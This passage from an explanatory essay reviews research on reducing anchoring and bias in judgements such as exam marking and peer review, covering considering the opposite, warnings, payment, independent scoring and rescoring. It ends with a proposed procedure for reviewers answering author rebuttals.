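Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why a first judgement might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested it with the kind of death penalty research described earlier, which had left both supporters and opponents more convinced of their own views. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) recounts that participants asked to be as objective as a judge or juror were just as biased as before. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. They no longer favoured the studies they agreed with, and their views didn't become more extreme. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, also found that considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair.

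Those experiments tested biased reading of evidence rather than anchoring on a number. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the idea on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter arrived in a dented ten-year-old Opel and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought it should sell for 2,800 Deutschmarks, and others 5,000. Each expert said whether this was too high or too low and then valued the car. Before the valuation, half of the experts heard that a friend had called the price too high (or too low), and had to give reasons against the price.

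The extra question cut the gap between the average high-anchor and low-anchor valuations from 1,043 Deutschmarks to 347. These averages give an anchoring index of 0.47 without the question and 0.16 with it. Each group had only 15 experts, though, and the reduction was only just statistically significant. The question also included the friend's opinion, so some experts may have responded to that opinion instead of to their own arguments.

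In a much larger experiment, reported in *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,221 British public managers and employees online. Participants set a deadline for answering emails from the public and rated an employee's performance, each time after seeing a high or low number. Some first had to give two reasons why the number was too high or too low.

| Judgement | Gap between anchor groups | Gap after giving reasons | Reduction |
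|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car, in Deutschmarks | 1,043 | 347 | 67% |
| Days allowed to answer an email | 20.0 | 13.8 | 31% |
| Employee's performance, out of 100 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 47% |

Giving two reasons takes about a minute, less time than any other remedy with good evidence behind it. More reasons aren't necessarily better. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a study of hindsight bias in which listing two reasons helped but listing ten didn't, perhaps because people who struggle to find a tenth reason conclude they were right all along.

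The main difficulty is that the experimenters told participants whether the number was too high or too low, which an examiner reconsidering a mark of 52 often doesn't know. A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues suggests that knowing the direction matters. They had 31 students estimate the chances of two political events after considering either 20 or 80 per cent. Some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Estimates moved in the direction of the arguments listed, whichever anchor the students had seen. They differed by 0.97 standard deviations between the two kinds of argument, compared with 0.65 between the two anchors.

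The arguments therefore seem to have shifted judgments separately, without eliminating the anchor's effect. Listing reasons to raise a mark would help an examiner whose first mark was too low, but it would make one whose first mark was right too generous. Asking for reasons in general would avoid this risk, but Nagtegaal and colleagues cite evidence that it works less well.

The remedy has better support than the theory behind it. Mussweiler and colleagues designed it to counteract selective accessibility, the idea that anchors bring matching facts to mind, and direct tests of that idea have mostly failed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that debiasing worked, but its overall results fitted selective accessibility less well than adjustment from an anchor. Perhaps listing reasons helps because it shows people which way to adjust. All this evidence concerns numbers that somebody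 else supplied, so it is still unknown whether the technique reduces the influence of an examiner's own first mark.

### Warnings, payment and accountability

Warnings take almost no effort, but they don't seem to work. One of the experiments behind Epley and Gilovich's claim that warnings help with self-generated anchors had only 48 participants. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated it three times with 599 people in total. Their warning described an estate agent who thinks of the last house she assessed, and asked people not to make the same mistake. Adjustment from self-generated anchors rose slightly in one sample, stayed the same in another and fell in the third. The warning had no detectable effect on supplied anchors either. These results agree with the three replications by Röseler and colleagues described earlier.

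Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people can't adjust for a bias unless they know both its direction and its size. An examiner warned to beware of their first mark still doesn't know whether to add two marks or ten.

Longer training may do better than a warning, but the evidence for this isn't specific to anchoring. Scimex's *Change my mind* describes a review of 53 studies in which students learned to avoid thinking errors better through practice and feedback than through explanation alone. For anchoring itself, Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an educational programme for public employees that failed.

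In *Cognitive Biases*, the most generous test of whether payment reduces anchoring, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered some students in Nairobi about $130 for an accurate answer and others a hundredth of that. The larger amount was more than a typical participant's monthly income. About 600 of the 1,236 students answered anchoring questions, roughly half of them for a prize. In one question, students considered a number built from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

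With the small prize, each extra point on the anchor raised the average answer by 0.49 points. With the large prize, it raised the answer by 0.51 points, although students spent 24 per cent longer on each question. The standard error is small enough to rule out a reduction in this effect of more than about 0.14. Enke and colleagues note that this counts against the resource-rational explanation of anchoring, which predicts less anchoring when the stakes are higher.

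The students could not have worked out how far away Jupiter is by trying harder, however much they were paid. Payment might help more when extra effort can uncover the answer, or when people know which way to adjust, as in Simmons and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, an exam board paying for extra time would have no good reason to expect more accurate marks.

Accountability means expecting to justify a judgement to somebody else. In 1983, Kruglanski and Freund found that people anchored less when they were more worried about being evaluated, but they used a task where careful thought could produce the right answer. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a study in which having to justify decisions made politicians worse at reaching informed ones. Large recent replications have tested warnings and payment, but seemingly not accountability.

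Anchoring probably depends in part on which decisions people have to justify. An exam board that requires a written reason for every changed mark, but none for an unchanged one, gives examiners an incentive to leave marks alone. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that incentive but add paperwork.

### Scoring before hearing from anyone else

If panel members write down their scores before they talk, nobody's first opinion can pull on anyone else's. A simple formula gives the value of this independence. If n reviewers are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of r, then:

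effective number of reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If four reviewers hear each other's views before scoring and their errors reach a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as 1.6 reviewers with independent errors, even though the funder has paid for four. Scoring separately never makes reviewers fully independent, because they have similar training and read the same misleading sentences.

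The evidence that scoring before discussion helps is indirect. In one experiment, reviewers who saw invented scores often moved towards them. In another, the order of speakers made no detectable difference at ICML, where everyone had already written a review. Neither experiment compared panels that scored before talking with panels that didn't. Scoring first adds little work if everyone has to read the submission anyway, but much more on panels where most members rely on a colleague's summary.

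Scoring before discussion also gives every reviewer an initial score to anchor on. A panel could avoid this by averaging the initial scores and using the discussion only to correct factual mistakes, but it would then lose anything a persuasive colleague might have added on matters of judgement.

### Rating each quality before the whole

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) recommends the mediating assessments protocol for choices such as whether to buy a competitor. Evaluators decide in advance which qualities matter and rate each one separately before reaching an overall verdict. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, adds that evaluators should compare each quality with similar cases where possible, and that the decision meeting should review each rating separately. In an interview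 carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition". If evaluators haven't yet formed an overall impression, it can't influence their separate ratings.

No published trial seems to have compared the full protocol with an ordinary meeting. Support for the protocol comes mainly from research on job interviews, where structured interviews outperform unstructured ones. Halo effects in marking also make it plausible that separate ratings would help. If new evidence arrives later, separate ratings also show which part of the verdict it affects.

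The ratings may still influence each other when one person gives them all, just as one estimate can shift the next on the same scale. *Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a web summary of the protocol, recommends a different analyst for each quality. That could mean five people reading a proposal instead of one. Someone still has to consider the whole because qualities interact; in a proof, for example, clear writing doesn't make up for a fatal error.

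Marking question by question applies the same principle to exams, but it can be slow even for one person. Blackman (2017), in *Grading to Avoid the “Anchoring Heuristic”*, describes marking one law exam question a day without looking at earlier scores. Two ten-question exams, with about 80 students in each class, took about 20 days. Blackman also noticed a tendency to mark the first few papers generously, so each question began with a different student. Changing the starting point takes no extra time, and other markers could do it without adopting the rest of the system.

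### Scoring afresh, or asking someone new

An examiner who edits an old score starts from the anchor. Scoring afresh means rereading the work and scoring it as if the old score didn't exist. The blog post *Anchoring and Adjustment* similarly suggests throwing away implausible first guesses entirely, but warns that this may not be enough. In the metastudy, a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. Hiding an old score may therefore achieve little if the examiner still remembers it.

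Scoring everything again from scratch takes a second full reading and adds new random errors. Suppose an overall score is the average of four ratings, each with a typical error of one point. If a reviewer redoes all four and the new errors are independent of the old ones, chance alone will typically move the overall score by about 0.7 points. If the reviewer redoes only the one rating that the new evidence affects, the typical chance movement falls to about 0.35 points.

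Giving the revised work to a new evaluator removes the first evaluator's anchor, as long as nobody tells them the old score. But the new evaluator needs time to read everything and may be harsher or more lenient than the old one. In Ofqual's experiment, a single blind re-mark was further from the true score than a review by someone who could see the first mark. At a journal, new reviewers may also raise objections that the authors had no chance to address in their revision.

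### A procedure for answering a rebuttal

A reviewer who receives a rebuttal could combine the remedies that take less effort. The procedure proposed below is based on the evidence but has not been tested.

1. Before opening the rebuttal, list what each part of the first score rested on. Write specific grounds, such as "no comparison with the standard method", instead of general ones such as "careless work", which are harder to take back.
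2. Read the rebuttal and mark each ground as removed, weakened or still standing. A promise to fix something later removes nothing. If an answer is debatable, ask whether it would have seemed convincing in defence of a paper you liked.
3. Look for other ratings that depended on a ground the rebuttal has removed, even if the authors don't mention them.
4. Cover the old scores, reread the relevant pages and rescore only the affected parts.
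5. Work out the new total and compare it with the old one.

In the invented example below, a reviewer first gave a paper 4 out of 10, the average of four ratings.

| Quality | Ground for the first rating | After the rebuttal | First | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No comparison with the standard method | Removed: the reviewer had missed it in an appendix | 2 | 7 |
| Importance | Improvement seemed too small to matter | Weakened: the comparison shows a larger one | 3 | 5 |
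| Originality | A useful twist on a known idea | Stands | 6 | 6 |
| Clarity | Methods section hard to follow | Stands: the authors only promise to rewrite it | 5 | 5 |
| Overall | | | 4 | 5.75 |

A reviewer who only edited the 4 might have raised it to 5 and felt generous. The final comparison is meant to catch mistakes in either direction. If the total has barely moved, the reviewer should be able to name the problems that still keep it low. If it has jumped, they should check that they haven't rewarded the same answer twice. They shouldn't choose a score between 4 and 5.75 out of caution, because that would give weight to the 2 for evidence, which no longer deserves any.

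Correcting only the mistakes that authors point out tends to make scores too high, because authors rarely mention mistakes in their favor. Reviewers could offset some of this by also rereading the basis for the highest rating. At 15 minutes per review, the procedure would add 2,500 hours of work at a conference with 10,000 reviews, and reviewers often don't find time to reply to authors at all.

A larger version of Liu and colleagues' broken-figure experiment could test the procedure. Half of the reviewers who saw the frozen figure could edit their scores as usual while the other half followed the five steps, and researchers could compare both with a control group.

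### Does hiding a first opinion waste information?

Hiding earlier judgements wastes information if nobody ever looks at them. A first examiner may have spotted a copied paragraph or deciphered a line of terrible handwriting, and a second examiner with a clean copy may miss both. But the second examiner can mark the clean copy first and then see the earlier mark and comments. This keeps the information, and the main drawback is the time a full second marking takes.

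Hiding the first mark from the second examiner is easiest to justify when someone will average the two marks. In Fearnley's study, pairing examiners improved accuracy more when the second couldn't see the first mark. Independence also matters when people treat agreement between marks as a sign of reliability. If only one person's mark will count and there is no time for a separate first reading, seeing a competent colleague's mark and comments is usually more useful than independence.

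Revised work raises a slightly different question, because the first examiner's updated mark may be too close to their old one. Suppose it falls short by b marks on average, a new examiner marks the work without seeing it, and each has an independent random error of typical size s. Averaging the two marks is more accurate than using the new mark alone if:

b < √2 × s

With a typical error of 6 marks, the limit is about 8.5. The examiners in the dissertation example fell 8 marks short, so including their mark would reduce the typical error only from 6 to 5.8. With no shortfall, it would reduce the error to 4.2. With a shortfall of 12, it would increase the error to 7.3, so the exam board should use the new mark alone.

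Nobody can observe the shortfall for a single piece of work, so an exam board would have to estimate it from a trial or judge it from what went wrong. If the first examiner marked the wrong file, the board doesn't need the formula and should give a new examiner a clean copy without the old mark.
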